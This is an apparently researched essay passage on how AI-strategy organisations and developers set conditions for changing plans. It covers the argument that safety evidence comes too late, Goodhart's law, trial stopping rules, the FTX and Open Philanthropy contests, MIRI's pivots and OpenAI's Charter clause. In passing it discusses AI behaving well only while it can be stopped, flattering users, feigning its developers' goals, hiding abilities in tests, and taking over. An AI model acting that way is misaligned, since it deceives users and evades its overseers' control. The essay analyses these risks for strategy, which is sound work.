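Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important evidence about superintelligence will come too late. In *A Closer Look at Before and After* they divide AI development at the moment when a system first becomes able to kill everyone. Developers can test safety methods only before that moment, but the methods have to work after it. They compare this with testing whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, and he never has to choose how to act when no one can stop him. Applying the test results to a more powerful system requires a theory of how a mind changes as it gains power, and no one can test such a theory in advance under real conditions.

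*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that measurements don't help much without a theory, and gives the example of the Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its operator, OceanGate, answered worries about the hull by pointing to its acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In January 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. On a dive in July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate treated it as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives and imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

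They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from any noticeable disaster. An AI that humans can still stop is by definition not a superintelligence. If a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a biological weapon, its developer may say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. They cite COVID as a precedent. Scientists could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, yet in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. NASA did learn from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, but its engineers understood every component and could trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking pipe. AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

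Other researchers expect to learn a lot from smaller failures. Paul Christiano, who advised METR on its first policies, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that researchers get only one first try with a system that could take over, but he expects some of what they learn beforehand to carry over. He thinks they can get useful feedback by studying small-scale models of the failures they fear, as in ordinary research and development.

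The disagreement is about whether failures in weak systems have the same causes as failures in strong ones, which can be partly tested now. Christiano's view gains support if a repair developed on one generation of models keeps working in later, more capable ones, and the opposing view gains support if the same fault keeps returning in new forms. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. This supports their side only modestly, because companies also have commercial reasons to leave some flattery in. Even a long run of successful repairs would not fully answer them, because all of those repairs would have been made before the critical moment.

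Most conditions on a strategy do not depend on this dispute. Long before anyone builds a superintelligence, the foundation can observe whether governments act on test results, whether verdicts come before releases and whether developers respect them, because these are facts about institutions. Of its four conditions, only the blind trial of models trained to hide an ability depends on the dispute. A good result there would reassure Christiano more than it would reassure Yudkowsky and Soares.

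The Titan story also supports advance conditions in one respect. OceanGate lacked a theory that would predict which readings were dangerous, but it could have adopted a cautious rule, such as stopping passenger dives after any permanent change in strain until outside engineers had examined the hull. The drawback of such a rule is that it causes false alarms. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a warning shot will be useful only if people in government are ready to respond to it. They conclude that everyone should act now instead of waiting, but this does not follow for someone who finds the case for a halt weaker than they do. Such a person has good reason to decide now what would count as a warning.

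### Does a good reasoner need a rule?

A more basic objection is that a perfectly rational person gains nothing by fixing a rule in advance. Let e be the evidence that turns up, r(e) the action that a rule would require, and U the value of the result. Someone who waits can choose the best action a in the light of e, so

max over a of E[U | a, e] ≥ E[U | r(e), e]

where E is the expected value. Whatever the evidence is, free choice does at least as well as the rule, because anyone who is free can always choose what the rule would have required. The date on which someone wrote down a criterion also has no bearing on how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis.

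The inequality holds only if the later decision-maker reasons correctly and nobody else behaves differently because she is free to choose. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed what happens when others do react. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will build no dams to protect houses there, but people know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best choice. They build the houses, and the government builds the dams. It made the best decision available at each moment and ended up worse off than if it had been unable to change its mind. A plan with this defect is called time-inconsistent.

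Promises between AI developers can have the same defect. Suppose a developer promises to pause at some level of capability if its rival does too. The developer gains 5 from the rival's pause and loses 3 from its own (both numbers are invented), so it gains 2 if both pause. But once the rival has paused, the developer gains another 3 by breaking its promise. If the rival expects this, it won't pause, and both lose the benefit of the exchange. The developer would therefore benefit from a rule it could not reason its way out of.

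Few people will change what they do because they expect the foundation to move its grants in response, so time inconsistency gives the foundation little reason to bind itself. Its reason has to be the first premise, that its staff will judge the evidence badly later. Schelling (1980) describes a conflict of this kind within one person. As a boy he saw a film about an Antarctic explorer who had toughened himself in childhood, and he resolved to go to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he decided this, and it was, as Schelling puts it, a different boy who woke up in the night. People bind themselves when their resolve is strongest, but it is not obvious that they are also wisest then, since the warm boy did not know how cold he would be in the night.

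Whether to bind the later self therefore depends on whether its bias does more damage than its extra knowledge does good. The earlier example of the halt campaign allows a rough comparison. There the signal, a joint American and Chinese statement on chip inspections, had a 20% chance of appearing, and switching after it raised the probability of success by 0.03. Now suppose that in one case in ten something unforeseen follows the statement and makes a halt impossible, so that switching would lose 0.12. A strict rule is worth

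0.20 × (0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.12) = 0.003

Staff who are free to choose would notice the surprise and stay put, but would also talk themselves out of a share k of the switches they should make. Their freedom is worth

0.20 × 0.9 × (1 − k) × 0.03 = 0.0054 × (1 − k)

The rule is better if k is above about 44%. If surprises happen in one case in five, the rule is worth nothing, and staff who are free to decide do better unless they would never switch. Nobody knows k for an AI organisation. The experiments suggest that it is above zero but can't show that it is as high as 44%, so the case for a rule without exceptions is weak where surprises are common. Karnofsky's later case against binding commitments for AI developers also rests partly on their rigidity. Letting an outside judge suspend the rule avoids much of the loss from surprises, provided the judge is less biased than the staff.

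### Goodhart's law

Once people know which number will decide something, they try to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while advising the Bank of England, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

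The law affects the switching calculation because halt campaigners who know that an organisation is waiting for the joint statement have a reason to push for one whether or not the governments mean it. If they raise the chance of an empty statement from 10% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3. That is below the 3.7 needed to justify a switch, so an organisation that kept to its published condition would switch on evidence that had become too weak.

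Supporters of the current strategy can game an indicator too. The foundation's testers might persuade a friendly government to delay an unimportant model by a week. An organisation can guard against this by choosing indicators that are hard to fake, such as delays of at least three months. It can also have the judge keep some details secret, as with the sealed answers in the blind trial. Outsiders can't check a condition they haven't read, so the organisation could deposit the full text with the judge and publish it after the deadline.

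### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have decades of experience with rules for stopping trials early. They want to stop if one group of patients is clearly doing worse, but chance alone will produce some bad stretches. If a treatment has no effect, testing once for a difference at the usual 5% level gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing five times as the data accumulate, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to about 14%. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial early. Under a rule that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, a trial with five checks stops at the first only if the difference is larger than about 4.6 standard errors, and at the last if it is larger than about 2.0. A foundation that reviews a noisy indicator every quarter has the same problem, and will eventually see an alarming quarter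 even if its strategy is sound.

In many large trials, an independent committee checks the results for each group, which the doctors running the trial usually do not see. The Women's Health Initiative gave 16,608 postmenopausal American women either a combination of hormones or a placebo. Many doctors already prescribed the hormones, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. The investigators had named invasive breast cancer beforehand as the main harm to watch for and had set a boundary for it. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 of the planned 8.5 years, the committee found that the cancers had crossed the boundary and that the harms outweighed the benefits overall, and it recommended stopping the trial. The investigators did so and published the results in July.

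Another trial shows that a treatment can improve an indicator and still increase deaths. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, then gave some of them the drugs and others a placebo. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of the patients on two of the drugs had died, against 3.0% on placebo, and the investigators withdrew both drugs in April 1989. The number of developers that have adopted a safety policy is a similar intermediate indicator for an AI strategist. It is worth tracking only if someone also checks whether the policies change what developers do.

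Monitoring committees generally treat their boundaries as guidance, because a single number can't account for side effects or news from other trials. When a result crosses a boundary, outsiders must meet and decide what to do, but the crossing doesn't settle the decision automatically. AI organisations can easily copy that arrangement by letting people who don't work on a strategy see the results first and recommend what to do. But they can't use the same statistics, because a trial has a control group and thousands of patients who all face the same treatment, whereas the foundation will see a handful of government decisions, each with its own causes.

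### Trials that departed from their stated outcomes

Researchers also state in advance which outcomes a trial will measure, so that they can't pick the flattering ones afterwards. Over six weeks, the COMPare project at Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, compared the reports of all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. On average, each report gave 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones correctly, and added more than five new outcomes without declaring them. The team found that 58 of the 67 reports needed a letter of correction. The journals published only 23 of the letters, although all five had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

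Some of the departures were surely harmless, and a researcher may have a good reason to change an outcome. The rules allow changes that the report declares and explains, but enforcement failed. Although the plans were written down, many of them publicly, hardly anyone had compared them with the reports before the COMPare team did, and editors who could have ruled on the discrepancies often defended what they had published.

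This is discouraging for AI strategy, because trials have registries, standard forms and professional editors, and organisations choosing between AI strategies have none of these. But these organisations' conditions are far fewer than the outcomes of clinical trials, so one person with dated copies could check them all. The foundation could pay a critic to do this and give the critic the right to publish the result on its website.

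### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

On 7 August 2013, with its interest rate at 0.5%, the Bank of England promised not to raise the rate at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It wanted households and companies to borrow and spend without fear of an early rise. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank's forecast implied that reaching 7% would probably take about three years. The promise would lapse if the Bank's rate-setting committee expected inflation of 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, if people's expectations of inflation moved away from the target, or if a separate committee at the Bank saw a serious threat to financial stability.

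By January 2014 the official unemployment figure was 7.1%. None of the escape clauses had come into effect, but companies had hired many more people than the Bank expected while output per worker stayed weak, so falling unemployment no longer meant that the economy was close to its limits. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with looser guidance based on how much spare capacity the economy had, and published forecasts for many more indicators. Unemployment dropped below 7% in the figures released that April. The Bank cut its rate in 2016 and did not raise it until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3%.

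The Bank kept its promise, which was not to raise interest rates before unemployment fell to 7%. It had not promised to raise them afterwards. But it had used unemployment as a proxy for something harder to measure, and within months the proxy stopped being reliable, although nobody had manipulated the figure. The escape clauses did not help because they covered dangers the Bank had foreseen, such as inflation, but not the failure of the indicator. The Bank also judged most of the arrangement itself. It explained the change openly, but the public had to take its word that the new guidance was a better reading of the economy and not a way out of an awkward position.

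A central bank can correct a mistake when it next sets its rate a few weeks later, but a foundation that has dismissed its testing staff may not get them back. Like a central bank that uses unemployment as a stand-in, AI strategists depend on indirect measures, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, and these can change faster than unemployment. Next to each threshold, they could write down what the number is supposed to represent, so that a judge can tell whether it still does. They should also prepare the planned action as soon as they publish the condition, because a threshold that everyone expects to be reached in three years may be reached in less than one.

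## Funders and research institutes that named what would change their plans

On 23 September 2022, Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Future Fund, published three probabilities about AI and how far each would have to move to change the fund's thinking. He offered large prizes to anyone who could move them that far. The fund got its money from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was one of its top priorities. Beckstead strongly suspected that the fund was making at least one serious mistake about AI. AI might be a "misguided sideshow", it might deserve even more attention, or the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem.

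### The Future Fund's prize

| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If developers build AGI by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Developers will build AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Developers will build AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved an estimate to one of these thresholds, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of the fund's position.

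The $500,000 thresholds require moderately strong evidence. Going from 15% to 35% takes evidence about three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and going from 20% to 45% takes evidence with a ratio of about 3.3. But entrants had to supply arguments, which often move people less than that on their own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the worried group's change of mind corresponds to a ratio of only 1.3.

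Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject to admit a mistake. He therefore planned to have Good Judgment, a forecasting company, choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could still receive $200,000 or more. This was a sensible precaution against escalation of commitment, but the panel could not require the fund to change its estimates or grants.

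The organisers answered "We don't know" to the question of what could substantially alter their views. They liked clear deductive arguments and explicit probabilities, and thought a group of technical experts might persuade them by explaining why they had reached quite different conclusions. Beckstead was more specific about the risk of catastrophe. He largely agreed with a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker, and would probably change his estimate if someone convinced him that the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises should be much higher or lower.

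Several readers still didn't know what Beckstead's cruxes were. One pointed out that outside reviewers had already criticised reports he relied on, apparently without changing his mind, and wanted to know why before writing another critique. Another replied that much of that criticism was about false precision and didn't offer a different answer.

An essay could show that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem without changing any of the three estimates, so it couldn't win a threshold prize on that basis. In reply to complaints, the organisers said they wanted to start with something they could communicate and judge fairly cleanly. But the omission mattered for strategy, as one reader explained. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% because she has no idea, or because she thinks MIRI's account of the danger has an even chance of being right. Only the second reason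 suggests a particular plan, locking down AI development. Another reader thought it would be easier to change the fund's view of what it would cost to make AI safe. If that cost were ten times higher, the fund's money would do as little good as if the risk were ten times lower.

A third discussion was about the size of the prizes. Some readers wanted the fund to pay for small changes of mind too, in proportion to their size. One objected that the value of a change grows roughly with the square of its size. If a funder splits its budget between plans for early AGI and plans for late AGI, with diminishing returns on both, a small change of mind moves a small amount of money, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good. A change ten times as large moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar is also about ten times as large, so the change is worth about a hundred times as much.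 This supports paying mainly for large changes, although for a funder that splits its budget, the value of a change doesn't jump at 35% or 45%.

The prize therefore had exact thresholds, but Beckstead didn't specify which grants would grow or shrink if they were met. He wrote only that better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. Entrants had until 23 December, but the fund set no date for publishing its revised estimates. Beckstead also warned that the estimates were his own and didn't necessarily represent the views of his team or its funders.

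In November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid. No other grantmaker could take over the fund's conditions, because they depended on what Beckstead believed rather than on observable events.

Outsiders can still ask whether the forecasts of 2026 would have crossed the 45% threshold for AGI by 2043. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 in July 2026. That puts more than half the probability before 2043, which is over the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May, and the median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. The chance by 2050 is then roughly

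0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and the chance by 2043 is lower still, so the panel is under the threshold. The institute's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, which leads to the same result if they share the 80%.

The definitions explain part of the gap. Metaculus asks about a single system that passes a list of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car. The institute's panel defines the threshold as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Beckstead required a transformation as profound as the one that would follow if AI could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. A system might pass Metaculus's tests years before that. Even a forecaster sure the threshold has been crossed can't tell what the fund would have done in response.

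### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023), since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed with the smaller AI Worldviews Contest, which it described as the spiritual successor to the Future Fund's competition. It offered six prizes worth $225,000 in total and asked about the probability of AGI by 2043 and of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but set no thresholds. A panel of its employees would choose the essays that most informed their thinking, giving two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the concepts.

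The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants wouldn't aim their essays at one person's beliefs. Open Philanthropy did publish the range of their estimates, about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The first range runs exactly from the Future Fund's lower threshold to its upper one, and the second is wider than the gap between the thresholds. People working for one funder already disagreed by more than the change that Beckstead thought would significantly alter his fund's thinking. Either these probabilities matter less to grants than he assumed, or some judges would have spent the money quite differently. A funder in this position has to decide whose estimate counts before it can set a threshold.

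Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and named six winners.

| Prize | Winner | Subject or claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun safety methods |
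| $37,500 | David Wheaton | An AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe from comparable past events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk |

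At least four of these essays argue against a reason for alarm, and the judges deserve some credit for rewarding them. But a prize did not mean that an essay had persuaded anyone, since Schukraft wrote that the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they disagreed with. He added that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. He also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

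Schukraft's announcement doesn't include any judge's estimates from before and after the contest or report any change in grants. The judges had to assess how far each essay changed their beliefs, so they could have published those changes anonymously. Open Philanthropy could also have used the essay on markets to set a condition for changing its plans. People who expect either great wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so long-term real interest rates should rise once investors expect AGI. A funder that found this convincing could name an interest rate at which it would move money from slow research to plans that work quickly.

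Open Philanthropy also gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract, slightly more than all six prizes combined, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions about its questions. This tested Beckstead's view more directly than an open essay contest, because the superforecasters addressed the premises he had said might change his mind. Neither the contract nor the contest committed anyone to making different grants.

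### The research that MIRI gave up

MIRI has changed its strategy several times since its founding in 2000. Its founders originally wanted to speed up smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on how to make AI safe, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

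In 2017 MIRI began new lines of research into building AI that people could understand and steer from the start, as an alternative to the methods behind today's neural networks. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and one of the three people whose ideas had started the research, wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that nobody involved expected it to end soon. He admitted that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. MIRI had also decided to keep most of its results private, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI, and Soares accepted that this would make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support.

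He also mentioned that MIRI had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he didn't list them. A list with a deadline could have served as a condition for changing its plans. MIRI could have kept the list secret by giving it to a trusted outsider, who would report only whether its researchers had achieved enough of the feats in time.

MIRI made predictions about its public research on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The researcher Scott Garrabrant gave his forecasts for 2018 in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) and graded the results himself for MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019).

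| Area of research | Prediction for 2018 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| How an AI can model a world that it is part of | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How to build AI that people can trust with a task | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop parts of an AI working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five areas fell short, but no grade would have triggered a change of plan. MIRI warned that the grades were not a good guide to its overall progress, since more of its work had been private than Garrabrant expected. It then made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose. Donors lost the yearly grades at a time when MIRI's largest focus was research they couldn't see.

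The earlier predictions show how new categories can hide an inaccurate prediction. For 2016, MIRI predicted a 1 for one topic and a 3 for each of two others, and the grades were 4, 1 and 2. When it later merged the three topics, the combined topic had a prediction of 3 and a grade of 4, which looks quite accurate. MIRI pointed this out itself, but an organisation with more reason to hide its errors might not have, so the rule for revising a condition should cover changes to the categories as well as to the threshold.

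By the end of 2020 the private research had gone badly too. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote more bluntly that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't cite any standard for failure that MIRI had set earlier. His main reason was slow progress, which would be useless if AGI arrived first. He couldn't say whether the researchers had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. This is the Duhem-Quine problem again, and some of his colleagues kept trying to rescue the research because they still believed in the theory.

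After the decision, some staff left, others moved to different research, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled. It had no replacement programme ready and remained pessimistic about most of the methods that other researchers favoured. MIRI gave up the programme to free its researchers' time to look for a better one, whereas Lakatos thought that scientists give up a programme only when they already have a better rival.

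MIRI's case is also a counterexample to the simplest account of escalation of commitment, in which people persist with projects they started. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped to invent the research, and they ended it themselves without a written rule. A rule might still have saved time. MIRI was already disappointed with the concrete results in December 2019, but it continued for another year, during which the whole organisation spent slightly more than $7.4 million. Perhaps the extra year was a reasonable gamble, but nobody outside MIRI can tell without the list of expected feats.

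### From research to a campaign for a halt

In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research, in order to bring about an international halt. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in technical solutions, but had become less hopeful that anyone would find one in time and more hopeful about persuading the public and governments.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made AGI seem closer. In a poll that autumn, its researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. People had also responded better than expected to warnings about extinction. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and hundreds of scientists and the heads of three AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US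 Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

Visits to a magazine's website are weak evidence of what governments would sign. The forum is more relevant because it involved people who could pass laws, although a senator can ask about doom without committing to anything. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. If so, MIRI may have been justified in substantially changing its mind, but Bourgon cited no earlier statement that this kind of response would lead MIRI to change its strategy.

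Bourgon compared policy work with the alternatives and considered every alternative even less likely to save the world. One reader reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. Bourgon planned to continue some research, but this only partly answers the objection, because the reader also worried about discouraging researchers elsewhere.

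Bourgon wrote that MIRI should drop any strategy that turns out to be wrong, but he didn't say what evidence would show that the new strategy was wrong. He argued that even if policymakers were not receptive at first, the work could lay the foundations for a response to a later disaster. That may be true, but if a warm reception in 2023 was a reason to adopt the plan, then by the conservation of expected evidence, a cool reception later is a reason to doubt it.

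A footnote to the announcement records a disagreement that is closer to testable. A dissenting colleague thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The colleague also expected more from influencing decision-makers in AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. That period ends around the beginning of 2027. By December 2026 no government had agreed to a halt and the strongest American bills were still before Congress, so the colleague was right to expect slow progress on the kind of regulation MIRI most wanted. This doesn't show that the alternative would have done better, because the companies also kept training more powerful models throughout those three years.

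## OpenAI's and Meta's conditional promises

An AI company that changes its strategy might have to give up its main business, whereas a funder would move its grants. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It was worried that a race in the final stages would leave developers too little time for safety precautions.

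Unlike most capability tripwires, the clause names an alternative strategy, working on someone else's project. The promise also fits OpenAI's mission, which the company says it would consider fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

### What the clause leaves open

OpenAI writes that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so this threshold is only an example. OpenAI planned to settle the details in a separate agreement each time. Each agreement would need the rival's consent, and a company that is close to succeeding may not want its closest competitor inside its laboratory.

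The Charter doesn't name a judge, so OpenAI's own leaders would probably decide whether a rival was close enough. Much of the evidence would be secret, and saying yes would be enormously expensive for the company. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The board of the nonprofit that controls the company could decide instead, but nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board, according to the critical review *OpenAI Report Card*. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, the former METR adviser, who joined in September 2026.

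"Value-aligned" could mean that a project shares OpenAI's values, or that it wants AGI to benefit everyone. Either way, two careful companies can disagree about whether a rival qualifies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Supporters of either company could conclude that the other had the wrong values. "Safety-conscious" would be easier to check. OpenAI could require, for example, that outsiders test the rival's models and publish the results.

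"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff, chips and model weights. This matters because stopping might achieve little by itself. Suppose the rival is 12 months ahead of OpenAI and 13 months ahead of a third developer. If OpenAI drops out, the rival gains only one extra month for safety work before someone catches up. It would gain far more if OpenAI lent it enough computing power to do twice as much safety research in that time. With five frontier developers, the clause would work much better if the others had made the same promise. Competition law might also be an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete.

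OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence what AGI does to society. If the company falls behind, an executive can cite one part of the Charter as a reason to stop and another as a reason to catch up.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, and its text has not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that the Charter's conditional promise would have ended by default under an earlier plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, but survived in the final plan. The final plan kept the nonprofit in control and made the business a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated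 public purpose as well as profit.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. The new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use.

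Neither condition comes with a clear rule for changing the Charter. The memorandum lists decisions that need the nonprofit's written approval and others that need 21 days' notice to the attorney general, but neither list includes changes to the Charter. One item mentions the company's "Delaware charter", but that means its certificate of incorporation, not the Charter. Delaware must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, though lawyers could argue about whether dropping the clause would be one. Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, which gives California's attorney general a possible way to enforce the promise. The rival that is supposed to receive the help probably couldn't enforce it there.

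Another condition may strengthen the clause more, because it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If helping a rival counts as a safety issue, directors couldn't refuse just because it would wipe out most of the company's value. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it takes "safety and security" to cover, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, but neither agreement mentions a power to make the company help a rival.

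### Had a rival met the condition?

In March 2026, critics argued that OpenAI's condition had been met. They are right only if AGI is likely within two years and a safety-conscious rival, most obviously Anthropic, is ahead of OpenAI in building it.

Altman himself supplied evidence for the first claim when, as Not For Private Gain notes, he said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. On the second claim, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the first half of 2026 was "pretty rough" and that OpenAI was hardly part of the conversation about AI for coding. At the start of the year, Anthropic received three quarters of what some 120,000 companies spent on its and OpenAI's tools.

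The two claims don't combine well. Altman's forecast was about OpenAI's own system, so if he is right, a rival would have to be even faster to come close to AGI "before we do". A high chance that somebody will build AGI also doesn't mean that any particular project will. If three developers each had a 30% chance of succeeding within two years, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

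1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

although none of them would be near the 50% in the Charter's example. Forecasters outside the company were also less optimistic than Altman. The Metaculus median of October 2032 implies less than an even chance within two years for all developers together.

Sales are also a poor measure of progress towards AGI. By September the two companies' shares of that spending were roughly equal again. If OpenAI had used spending as its indicator, the clause's condition might have been met in January but no longer met by autumn, after OpenAI had already given its staff and chips to Anthropic. A usable clause would need to specify how long a lead must last.

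A stronger criticism is that nobody can tell whether the trigger has been met. Brockman described Anthropic's lead as a commercial problem that OpenAI solved with "painful behind-the-scenes work". That was a reasonable response to losing customers, and it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI could respond the same way to a lead that did bring a rival close to AGI, and the Charter contains no scheduled check that would make its leaders consider which kind of lead they faced.

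### The April 2026 principles

On 26 April, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He doesn't mention the Charter or a promise to help a rival. In June OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that these five principles guide its work.

Desmarais compared the new text with the 2018 version and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", which overstates the evidence. A copy of the Charter page from 16 August 2026 still contained the clause, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. OpenAI had therefore omitted the promise from its new principles but left it on its website. Not For Private Gain wrote that the company had given little public indication of how it regarded the commitment. The coalition asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it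 still stood by the clause and how it had prepared to carry it out. It is uncertain whether the page has changed since September.

The new text's closest equivalent to the clause is a passage under "resilience". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before going further with its own work. This could delay OpenAI longer than most of its other commitments would, but it is a forecast and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

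Altman reserves the right to change the principles because nobody can predict AI's future well, so OpenAI must be ready to revise its positions as it learns, and because the company now has far more influence than it used to. His example of learning is GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI was nervous about releasing in 2019. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. He now calls the worry misplaced but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, the strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each one.

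These are sensible reasons to allow revisions, though some people would also see a commercial motive. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* treats the document partly as a defence of business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power with relatively little revenue. But Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change. By that standard, the company owes the public an explanation if it has dropped the clause. If it hasn't, it could have prevented the confusion by saying so in the document.

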